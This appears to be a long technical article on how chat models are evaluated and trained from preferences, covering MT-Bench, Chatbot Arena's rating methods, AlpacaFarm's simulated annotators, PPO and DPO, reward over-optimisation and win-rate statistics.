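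A direct comparison can pick up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. The June 2023 leaderboard covered 28 models, which form 378 pairs. With 80 questions of two turns each, judging every pair takes 60,480 verdicts, or twice that if the answers are shown in both orders. Measuring win rates against one of these models as a fixed reference would take only 27 pairs and 4,320 verdicts.

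In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and grades it from 1 to 10. The same 28 models need 4,480 grades, and a new model adds only 160. A model's grade doesn't depend on its opponent, so it doesn't shift between pairings as Vicuna's totals did. But the judge may give the same grade to two answers that it could have separated by comparing them directly. Grades may also drift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes, and OpenAI updated its GPT-4 service that June. In the team's tests, GPT-4's separate grades nearly always favoured the same answer as its direct comparisons when neither method produced a tie. The leaderboard used single-answer grading because it was cheaper. A model's MT-Bench score is the average of its 160 grades.

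Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to either format. GPT-4 first solves the problem without seeing the models' answers, and the evaluators then include its solution in the judging prompt. On ten maths questions judged in both orders, this cut GPT-4's judging failures from 14 to 3 out of 20. The method only works for questions that have a definite answer. If GPT-4's solution is wrong, the judge may penalise a correct answer.

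GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 7.94 on MT-Bench. Vicuna-13B scored 6.39, which would be 80% of ChatGPT's quality by the team's earlier method of dividing one score by the other, even though this version had more training data than the March version. LLaMA-13B's score fell from 74% of Vicuna's to 41%. Both the questions and the format had changed, so it is unclear how much each contributed, but the lower percentages illustrate how much the earlier 90% figure depended on the test.

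GPT-4 averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, which left later models only about one point to gain. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a new test from difficult prompts that visitors had typed into the Arena. With GPT-4 judging both tests, the gap between proprietary models and the best open ones was wider on the new test than on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench questions have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. MT-Bench scores are therefore unlikely to separate the leading models of 2025 and 2026, which are all far stronger than the 2023 GPT-4.

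### From anonymous votes to ratings

The Arena also addressed the Vicuna test's lack of a good way to put many models on one scale. LMSYS's launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), calls for a system that can rank models that have never been compared directly and can place a new model after relatively few comparisons.

Visitors to the site can ask anything and can keep talking to both anonymous models before they vote. They can pick one model, declare a tie or choose "both are bad", and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The team later began discarding conversations that mention a model or company by name, since these could reveal which model was answering. Voters aren't paid but get free access to the models.

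At first, the team turned votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess. If models $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as half. After each vote, $A$'s rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is the actual result and $K$ sets the size of the steps. The first ranking, based on 4,700 votes, gave Vicuna-13B 1169 points and LLaMA-13B 932, so Vicuna's expected score was 0.80. Another win over LLaMA would have earned Vicuna only $0.2K$ points, while a loss would have cost it $0.8K$.

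Vicuna came first among the nine open models in that ranking, and Alpaca-13B came fourth with 1008 points. Visitors and GPT-4 both preferred Vicuna to the other two LLaMA models, but the visitors' votes implied smaller margins. Vicuna's rating corresponds to an expected win rate of 72% against Alpaca and 80% against LLaMA, whereas GPT-4 had preferred Vicuna to each of them on more than 90% of its own questions. The change of judge is only one possible reason for the gap, because the visitors also asked different questions and 4,700 votes are few for nine models.

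Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes, because recent results have more influence than old ones. This suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years, but a model with fixed weights doesn't improve between votes. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update with some 130,000 votes, announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model $m$ a fixed strength $\xi_m$, and the chance that $m$ beats $m'$ is

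$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with one unit of $\xi$ equal to about 174 Elo points. But the team now estimates the ratings from all votes at once, by finding the strengths that make the recorded results most probable, so the order of the votes no longer matters. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that if true fixed strengths exist, this method converges to them as votes accumulate, while the running Elo calculation does not.

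The formula also predicts win rates for pairs of models that have never been compared. If $A$ is one unit stronger than $B$, it should win 73% of their comparisons. If $B$ is also one unit stronger than $C$, then $A$ is two units stronger than $C$ and should beat it 88% of the time.

It is questionable to assume that a commercial model's strength is fixed, because companies can change their models without notice. When LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of GPT-4, the March version had 1201 points and the June version had 1152, which gives the March version an expected win rate of 57%. LMSYS was not sure that visitors really preferred the March version, because the two versions had mostly faced different opponents and perhaps different visitors.

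The December ranking also includes a later comparison between Vicuna and ChatGPT, the subject of the 90% claim. Vicuna-33B, a larger successor, had 1093 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1112. These ratings imply that people would prefer Vicuna-33B's answer about 47% of the time.

### Whose preferences the ratings reflect

That 47% may overstate Vicuna's quality. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students, serving as experts, re-judge 160 Arena comparisons and check the facts with a search engine. Visitors had given GPT-4 Turbo a win rate of 81% against Llama-2-13B, while the two experts gave it 89% and 87%. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, visitors gave it 76% and the experts 83% and 89%. Visitors disagreed with the experts more often than the experts disagreed with each other, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this difference to visitors' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors. Like the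 crowdworkers in the imitation study, visitors may therefore overrate a fluent but inaccurate model.

A rating also depends on what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo compare GPT-4's answers with Llama-2-70B's. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. If more visitors had asked about films, the two models' ratings would have been closer. They expect most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may not resemble those of a company's customers. They also note that the votes measure helpfulness, not safety.

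### The Arena in 2025 and 2026

The Arena has become a business that makes its money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies. In its January funding announcement, under the name LMArena (2026), the company reported five million monthly users and a valuation of $1.7 billion. The companies it says it works with include OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it ranks. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* covers a study that accused the platform of letting large developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. LMArena disputes the accusation.

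According to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, a review of the rankings by the Iranian agency Mehr News, the Arena still calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, and its text leaderboard of 21 August 2026 covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes. The site also publishes the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold. In 2026 it added a factuality measure, which extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them. This helps catch errors that voters miss, but it appears alongside the preference score and doesn't correct it.

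The top models now have similar scores. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site ITHome, gives the text ranking for 9 to 15 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1526 points (±10), effectively tied with its sibling Gemini 4 Argon at 1522 (±5). The tenth model has 1497. If the Elo formula still applies to these scores, the leader would win 54% of its comparisons with the tenth model and 56% with the 28th. In the separate web development ranking, the leading models are further apart and in a different order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first, 70 points ahead of fourth-placed Gemini 4 Carbon, which gives it an expected win rate of 60% by the same formula.

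## AlpacaFarm: simulated annotators and the methods trained on them

GPT-4's grades and the Arena's votes compare finished models. Developers who train a model on comparisons need many more, with thousands for training and hundreds to test each new version. Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm to make such experiments affordable. Researchers would try several training methods on cheap labels from language models, then pay people to label data only for the best one. The simulated labels therefore need to rank the methods in the same order as human labels would, even if they don't produce a good model.

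### One experiment, two sets of annotators

Dubois and colleagues divided Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations into parts:

- 10,000 for instruction tuning
- 10,000 instructions for pairwise comparisons
- 20,000 instructions without labels, for methods that practise on new requests
- 2,000 for checking progress during development

AlpacaFarm set the remaining 10,000 instructions aside. The starting model, SFT 10k, was LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the first part. It wrote two answers to each instruction in the comparison set, and simulated annotators and crowdworkers each picked the better one.

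The team then ran the same experiment twice, once with simulated annotators and once with crowdworkers. In each version, the annotators supplied the labels used to train each method and judged the resulting model. Both versions measured win rates against text-davinci-003 on the same 805 test instructions.

The team tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 comparisons where most of the five student authors had agreed, and kept the 16 who matched the authors more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. This filtering is sensible quality control, but it also removes some of the disagreement between people and GPT-4 that the experiment is about. The human labels for the comparison set cost $3,000, and each evaluation of a model cost another $242.

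### Thirteen annotators and a coin toss

A single GPT-4 prompt already agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did, but its verdicts were too consistent. Dubois and colleagues compared one verdict with the majority of three others from the same source. The verdict differed from the majority 35% of the time for crowdworkers and 10% of the time for GPT-4. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes it as a general problem that language models' judgements show less disagreement than people's.

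To get more variety, the team used 13 simulated annotators. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on text-davinci-003. Their prompts differ in the number of worked examples, the output format and the number of pairs to judge at once. One GPT-4 prompt includes an explicit preference for long answers, and another for short ones. All 13 annotators sample their verdicts with some randomness, and the program shuffles the order of the two answers because the models often favour the first one.

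ChatGPT was hard to use as an annotator because it often replied that the choice depended on personal preference. The team either lowered the probability of words such as "Neither" and "Both" or had ChatGPT fill in a form with a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict. Even with these prompts, most of the variation between annotators came from the underlying model.

The pool's verdicts differed from its own majority 26% of the time, still less than the crowdworkers' 35%. For training, the team therefore added random errors. For each pair, the program tosses a coin. On heads it uses an annotator's verdict, and on tails it picks a winner at random. If the pool prefers answer A with probability $p$, the final label favours A with probability

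$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5p + 0.25$$

Flipping every verdict with a probability of 25% gives the same result, since $0.75p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.5p + 0.25$. A 90% preference becomes 70%, and a 60% preference becomes 55%. The favoured answer stays favoured, and stronger preferences stay stronger than weaker ones. The same formula applies to a model's win rate, so flipping would not change the ranking of models, and the team left it out of evaluation.

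Flipping matters in training because labels are limited. It halves every margin, so a 60–40 preference becomes 55–45, which takes about four times as many labels to detect. With the flips, single training labels differed from the majority 43% of the time, so the crowdworkers fall between the two versions of the simulator.

The coin toss also saves money, because half of the labels don't require a call to a language model. Per thousand labels, training labels cost $6, evaluation labels $12, and human labels $300.

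### How the methods learn from labels

Most of the methods in AlpacaFarm first train a reward model $\hat R_\phi$. This is a version of SFT 10k that outputs a single score for an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$. Write $y_j^+$ for the preferred answer in pair $j$ and $y_j^-$ for the other one. Training minimises

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_j \log \sigma\!\left(\hat R_\phi(x_j, y_j^+) - \hat R_\phi(x_j, y_j^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

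This is the Bradley-Terry model used for the Arena's ratings, applied to answers instead of chatbots. If the preferred answer scores one unit higher than the other, the reward model gives the label a probability of 0.73, and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. The pair adds 1.31 if the preferred answer scores one unit lower.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning method behind InstructGPT, then tunes the language model to get high scores. The model writes answers to the unlabelled instructions, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The goal is to maximise

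$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat R_\phi(x,y) - \beta\, d_\theta(x,y)\right], \qquad d_\theta(x,y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is SFT 10k, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the unlabelled instructions and the model's answers to them. The second term penalizes drift from SFT 10k, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose training has made each token of a 100-token answer 1.5 times as likely. The drift $d_\theta$ is then $100 \ln 1.5$, or about 41. With $\beta = 0.02$ the penalty is 0.8, so the answer has to score 0.8 units higher to offset it.

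Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. For a given reward function $R$, the model that maximises the PPO objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta\, d_\theta(x,y)$ plus a term that depends only on the instruction. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same instruction, so this expression can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss:

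$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\sum_j \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\, d_\theta(x_j, y_j^+) - \beta\, d_\theta(x_j, y_j^-)\right)$$

DPO therefore trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without writing any new answers during training.

Dubois and colleagues also tested five simpler methods. Best-of-$n$ leaves SFT 10k unchanged, draws $n$ answers to each request and returns the one with the highest reward score. Expert iteration applies best-of-$n$ to new instructions and then fine-tunes the model on the winning answers. Quark sorts the model's answers into groups by reward and trains on the top group, with a penalty for drift. Binary FeedME continues ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer of each pair. Binary reward conditioning trains on both answers, each marked "good" or "bad" at the start, and then uses the "good" marker when the model answers requests.

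### Which methods won

The simulated column shows win rates for models trained and judged in simulation, and the human column for models trained on human labels and judged by people. For models that came from elsewhere or weren't trained on comparison labels, only the judge differs between the columns. Standard errors are at most 1.8 points.

| Method or model | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
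|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, capped length | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT, capped length | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | 46.8 | not tested |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT 52k | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT 10k | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Quark | 35.6 | not tested |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4 | not tested |
| text-davinci-001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
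| LLaMA-7B | 11.3 | 6.5 |

Instruction tuning raised LLaMA's human win rate by 38 points, and PPO then added another 11. PPO training took less than two hours on eight A100 processors. Best-of-$n$ came second among the methods tested with human labels, but it generates many answers to every request. Expert iteration is meant to train the same improvement into the model, but it kept only part of the gain.

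Binary FeedME and reward conditioning did no better than SFT 10k. Dubois and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may therefore be important. That is hard to reconcile with their DPO result, since DPO tied with PPO in simulation without a separate reward model. Developers have since adopted DPO widely, including for Olmo 3.

The rank correlation of 0.98 covers all ten systems with both a simulated and a human win rate, but the team did not train four of them (GPT-4, ChatGPT, text-davinci-001 and untuned LLaMA). Their results can show whether simulated annotators judge as people do, but not whether training on simulated labels has the same effect as training on human ones. Among the other six, one adjacent pair swaps places between the two rankings, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/210$, or 0.94.

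That count is still generous, because SFT 10k and SFT 52k learned from no comparison labels at all. Only PPO, best-of-$n$, expert iteration and binary FeedME used labels in both versions of the experiment. These four rank in the same order in both, which is encouraging for a simulator, but with so few methods an exact match would happen by chance once in 24 times.

### The two mismatches

SFT 10k's win rate was 3.6 points higher than SFT 52k's when people judged the outputs, and 2.5 points lower when the simulated annotators did. Each win rate has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the standard error of the difference between two of them is about 2.4 points if the errors are independent. Chance could therefore explain both gaps, and the two models may be about equally good.

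People preferred the PPO model, which has only 7 billion parameters, to ChatGPT, but Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, partly so that they would fit into the simulated annotators' prompts. Its answers averaged 333 characters, while those of the PPO models trained on human labels averaged between about 500 and 680, depending on how long the models were trained. Both crowdworkers and simulated annotators tend to favour longer answers. On AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT had no cap, it won 89% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, compared with 44% for the PPO model. The preference for the PPO model over a ChatGPT that had to be brief is therefore a much weaker result than a preference over ChatGPT without the cap would be.

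The cap doesn't explain why the simulated annotators put ChatGPT 15 points ahead, since these annotators favour long answers about as much as people do. One reason may be that the two columns show different PPO models, one trained on simulated labels and one on human labels. Another may be that nine of the 13 annotators run on ChatGPT or GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour answers from their own underlying model, and both ChatGPT and GPT-4 have higher win rates with simulated annotators than with human ones.

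### When a higher reward means worse answers

Too much optimisation against a reward model can lower the win rate even as the reward score rises, which is called over-optimisation. To test for this, Dubois and colleagues ran PPO for different numbers of steps and gave best-of-$n$ and expert iteration different numbers of samples, then plotted the win rate against the average reward score. With human labels, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the score kept rising. The noisy simulated labels reproduced this pattern. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising, so a researcher relying on them would have trained for too long. The same researcher would also have picked the wrong method, because best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO under GPT-4's labels, whereas PPO was better with human labels.

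Over-optimisation happens because a reward score is only an estimate of quality. The best-scoring answer out of four is probably good, but the best-scoring answer out of a thousand may be one that the reward model badly overrates, because a larger sample is more likely to contain such an answer. PPO can also end up producing overrated answers, since it gradually trains the model toward whatever scores well. In AlpacaFarm, it performed best after 40 to 80 of 390 possible steps. Each step used 512 answers, so 40 steps amount to about one pass over the 20,000 unlabelled instructions.

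To find out which part of the simulator caused over-optimisation, the team tested the GPT-4 prompt and the pool of 13 annotators, each with and without flipped labels. Without flips, the win rate of best-of-$n$ kept rising with more samples in both cases. Flipping caused most of the over-optimisation, although the effect was strongest with the full pool. The team also tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation.

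The team adjusted the noise until the simulator over-optimised, so its match with human data isn't independent evidence that inconsistent labels cause over-optimisation in that data. The measured disagreement rates are better evidence, since crowdworkers were far less consistent than GPT-4.

Later experiments support the role of noise. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained one reward model on clean labels and another after flipping 30% of them, then ran PPO against each. A larger reward model scored the outputs in place of human experts. Its scores rose throughout training with the clean labels but fell late in training with the noisy ones. The final models had win rates of 74.3% with clean labels and 48.7% with noisy ones.

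Over-optimisation has another cause besides noise. As PPO changes the language model, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested a remedy on AlpacaFarm's instructions. It used reward models of 70 million parameters to tune a language model of 410 million, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's human labels stood in for the annotators. After one round of training, strong optimisation pushed the score given by the 7-billion-parameter model below zero. The team then repeatedly collected labels on the tuned model's new answers, trained a new reward model on all the labels so far, and restarted the language model from its original tuned version. This prevented the collapse, but the gains shrank after three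 rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that PPO over-optimised sooner with 20,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons than with the larger UltraFeedback set, and attributes this to a less accurate reward model.

An ordinary accuracy test, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two given answers, might not reveal the problem. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model with 25% random label noise and found that it remained competitive with one trained on the original labels, scoring 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of this kind. PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling both favor answers that score well, including ones that score well by mistake, so a reward model can be accurate on typical pairs and still be easy to exploit.

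The surest way to compare reward models is to train a language model with each one and have people compare the results, but this is too expensive to do routinely. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran this full test once, with votes from a public crowdsourcing platform, to find which of 12 cheaper measures best predict its outcome. Like AlpacaFarm, they validate cheaper substitutes, but for the full test of a reward model instead of for human labels.

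### How realistic the noise is

Other researchers have adopted AlpacaFarm's 25% noise rate. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses it to make the data closer to that in real applications. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested both 25% and 35%. At the lower rate, combining several reward models with a small penalty for drift kept performance close to its best even after 10,000 PPO steps, which makes the exact stopping point less important.

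Estimates for real data suggest that a 25% noise rate is plausible. Zhang and colleagues cite studies that put the noise in public comparison sets at 20% to 40%. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, they give 20% to 30%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. The spread is unsurprising because there is no answer key to check the labels against. Some of the "noise" may be honest disagreement about which answer is better.

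The larger problem is that AlpacaFarm flips every label with the same probability, so even a unanimous preference becomes a 75–25 split. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. An annotator may be unsure which of two poems is better but will rarely prefer an answer that ignores the request.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a simulator without this fault. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback scores both answers, and the simulator picks a winner at random using the Bradley-Terry probability. The higher-scoring answer wins 55% of the time if the scores differ by 0.2 and 95% of the time if they differ by 3, so the choices are noisier when the scores are close. However, this simulator requires a lot of human feedback to build, while AlpacaFarm's requires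 only prompts and access to a commercial model.

### Training for people on simulated labels

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on simulated labels would satisfy people directly, without retraining. Crowdworkers compared several models with text-davinci-003:

| Model | Source of comparison labels | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | crowdworkers | 55 |
| PPO | single GPT-4 prompt | 50 |
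| SFT 10k | none | 44 |
| PPO | 13 annotators with flipped labels | 43 |

The noisy simulator, which best imitates human labelling, produced the worst PPO model. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. They recommend the noisy simulator for comparing methods, because researchers can use its labels to predict how a method will behave with human labels. They recommend a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use, because consistent labels produce a better model.

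But noise can't be the whole explanation. The simulated evaluators, which use no flipped labels, rated PPO trained in simulation about 10 points above SFT 10k, while people saw no improvement. The PPO model had evidently learned something that the pool of 13 annotators liked and the crowdworkers did not. A researcher can therefore trust AlpacaFarm's ranking of methods more than its estimate of how much a particular model has improved.

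Many developers now train on model-generated labels, usually consistent ones. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the success of automatic judges in evaluation led many to use them to create preference data too. Developers commonly set the judge's sampling temperature to 0, which reduces the variance that AlpacaFarm deliberately increased.

How far AI labels fall short of human ones depends on the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares the book's title, cites evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. *RLTHF* (2025), however, found a gap on dialogue. It trained models with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare them with the initial tuned model. On HH-RLHF, training on GPT-4o labels gave a win rate of 49.2%, compared with 55.7% for human labels. On a Reddit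 summarisation task, the win rates were 59.2% and 60.2%, respectively.

The same study suggests a compromise. The researchers had people label the 6% or 7% of pairs where human judgement seemed most useful, used these labels to improve a reward model, and then used it to relabel the whole set. DPO on the new labels gave a higher win rate than DPO on human labels alone. A language model did the judging, so it is less certain that people would agree.

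Part of the gain from GPT-4's labels may also come from the weakness of the starting model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argues that reinforcement learning from AI feedback seems to help mostly because the demonstrations come from a weaker model than the judge. In its experiments, plain fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did better than the existing two-step methods. AlpacaFarm has the same mismatch, with demonstrations from text-davinci-003 and labels from GPT-4. Fine-tuning SFT 10k on GPT-4's answers might have produced the same six-point gain with less effort, but Dubois and colleagues did not test this.

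### Later tests of simulated preferences

Dubois and colleagues note that they validated AlpacaFarm on fairly simple, single-turn instructions, with models that all started from LLaMA-7B and human judgments from 13 crowdworkers. The simulator also needs a model much stronger than the one being trained, so developers at the frontier cannot use it. The best settings did not transfer from simulated to human labels. PPO worked best with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.02$ on human labels and 0.002 on simulated ones, because the two reward models' scores were on different scales. AlpacaFarm can therefore help researchers choose a method, but they still have to tune that method on human data.

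The small group of crowdworkers is a concern because another group might have given different verdicts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares automatic judges with several populations of annotators separately and finds that the populations disagree considerably on single items, which small leaderboards hide. AlpacaFarm's ranking covers only ten systems, so its high correlation doesn't show that the simulator would match other groups of people on individual answers.

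The closest recent counterpart to AlpacaFarm's validation is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in an earlier study of preferences, and had each of them talk to four models without knowing which was which. The models were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model after DPO on the earlier participants' pooled preferences, a version that had also learned individual preferences, and a model given a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's background, values and stated wishes for AI.

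GPT-4o's overall ranking of the models was almost the same as people's. When it held its own conversations with the models, the strength estimates correlated at 0.98 with those from people, and the order was the same. When it ranked transcripts of the participants' conversations, the correlation was 0.99, but the top two models swapped places. Both correlations cover only four models, and people saw little difference between the top two.

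For individual people, GPT-4o did much worse. It picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time from the real transcripts and 32% of the time from its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. As in AlpacaFarm, Kirk and colleagues got a good ranking from unreliable single verdicts, but with newer models and longer conversations. They used simulated users only for evaluation, so their study doesn't test whether simulated labels are good for training.

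Language models also predict individuals' ratings poorly in education. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) had language models predict how particular learners would rate feedback on their work. Without examples of a learner's earlier ratings, the rank correlation was around 0.1 for many models. Examples helped in every case, but the best result, from Gemini 3.5 Flash, was only 0.48. This may be tolerable for ranking general-purpose models, but it is a much bigger problem for adapting a model to one user.

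Simulation was also misleading about a method in at least one case. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) tested algorithms that infer a user's preferred style from the user's edits, first with simulated users and then with people. After the human trial, the researchers concluded that the algorithms gave no benefit and weren't worth the extra computation. The simulated users had exaggerated their preferences, which made those preferences easier to infer. Real participants often cut a passage without rewriting anything, which gave the algorithms much less to learn from.

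## Computing a win rate: test instructions, reference model and statistical error

AlpacaFarm ranks training methods by win rates that often differ by only two or three percentage points. How much such a gap means depends on the number and choice of test instructions and on the reference model.

### From verdicts to a percentage

For a model $m$, a reference model $r$ and $N$ instructions, the win rate is

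$$W(m, r) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

In the simplest version, the score $v_i$ on instruction $i$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. A model with 400 wins, 100 ties and 305 losses on 805 instructions has a win rate of 55.9%. Leaving out the ties would give 56.7%, and counting them as losses would give 49.7%, which is below 50% even though the model won more often than it lost. When ties count as 0.5, a model always scores 50% against itself, and $W(m, r)$ and $W(r, m)$ add up to 100%.

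AlpacaEval 2.0 instead uses the judge's probability of choosing the evaluated model's answer as the score. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. The prompt labels each answer with a single token, and the software reads the probability the judge assigns to each label as its reply. It then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. If the judge gives 0.6 to the evaluated model's label and 0.2 to the other, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

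This way, a close call counts as roughly half a point, without a separate category for ties. But the win rate is no longer the share of instructions won. If the judge favoured a model with a probability of 0.6 on every instruction, the model's win rate would be 60%, whereas a yes-or-no count would give 100%.

### The 805 instructions

AlpacaFarm's test set, which AlpacaEval also uses, combines five public sets:

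| Source | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Self-Instruct test set | 252 |
| Open Assistant test set | 188 |
| Koala, a chatbot for academic research | 156 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness test set | 129 |
| Vicuna's questions | 80 |

Dubois and colleagues wanted a test that resembled what people had typed into the public demo of Alpaca. The demo's terms of use did not allow them to publish those requests, so they used 200 of them as a private check. They selected these by hand from the logs, leaving out personal information, toxic or unsafe questions, and questions about the chatbot itself. They then calculated simulated win rates for 11 systems on both the private instructions and their own test. The two series of win rates had a correlation of 0.98 ($r^2 = 0.97$).

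The public instructions are therefore a good substitute for the demo instructions when systems have very different win rates. The systems tested had win rates from 11% to 79%, and a high correlation is easy to get over such a wide range. On 200 instructions, a win rate can have a standard error of 3.5 points, so the check can't show whether two similar systems would keep their order. The same simulated annotators judged both sets, so the check validates the choice of instructions but not the judge.

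The larger weakness is that many of the instructions are easy, including the Self-Instruct and Vicuna questions, which make up 41% of the set.

### From text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 Turbo

Dubois and colleagues chose text-davinci-003 as the reference because it was well studied and performed about as well as the models they were tuning. The first version of AlpacaEval kept it, but the strongest models were already far ahead of it. On its first leaderboard, ChatGPT had a win rate of 86.1%, Claude 88.4% and GPT-4 95.3%.

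A reference model becomes less useful in this way because its weak answers lose to good and excellent answers alike. GPT-4 lost only about 38 of the 805 comparisons, so a better model could add at most 38 wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an improvement that raises a win rate from 50% to 60% would raise GPT-4's from 95.3% to 96.8%. The standard error also shrinks as the win rate nears 100%, but by less than the gain does. On 805 instructions, the first gain is nearly six standard errors and the second is only two.

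The switch to GPT-4 Turbo in AlpacaEval 2.0 left strong models further below the 100% ceiling but crowded weak models together near zero. On the March 2024 leaderboard in Dubois and colleagues' paper on length control, Claude 3 Opus had an uncorrected win rate of 29.0%, and the bottom five systems had between 1.8% and 3.5%.

GPT-4 Turbo is starting to become too weak a reference model too. Qwen 2.5 32B, a fairly small open model, beats it 81.9% of the time after the correction for length. The judge is also dated. According to Klu, the AlpacaEval software has offered GPT-4.1 as a judge since August 2025, but its scores are not comparable with those on the published leaderboard.

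### Arena-Hard's more difficult prompts

A stronger reference can't make easy questions hard. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built a more difficult test, Arena-Hard, from what visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena:

1. They started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, conversations of several turns, and text in languages other than English.
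2. A clustering program sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities, such as being specific, requiring expert knowledge or calling for problem-solving.
4. They dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. This left more than 500 topics.
5. They picked 250 of these topics at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500.

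Arena-Hard's reference model is GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the usual judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale, from strongly favouring one to strongly favouring the other. It judges every pair in both orders, giving 1,000 verdicts per model for about $20. A bad loss lowers the score more than a narrow one, so the score isn't a plain win rate either.

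Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard with AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench on 20 models. For each test, they resampled the judge's verdicts 100 times to get a 95% confidence interval for every model's score. They then measured separability, the share of model pairs whose intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 166 of the 190 pairs (87.4%), length-controlled AlpacaEval 158, and MT-Bench only 43. Yet MT-Bench's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.90, close to Arena-Hard's 0.93. A test can therefore put models in roughly the right order without giving much reason to trust its ranking of any particular pair.

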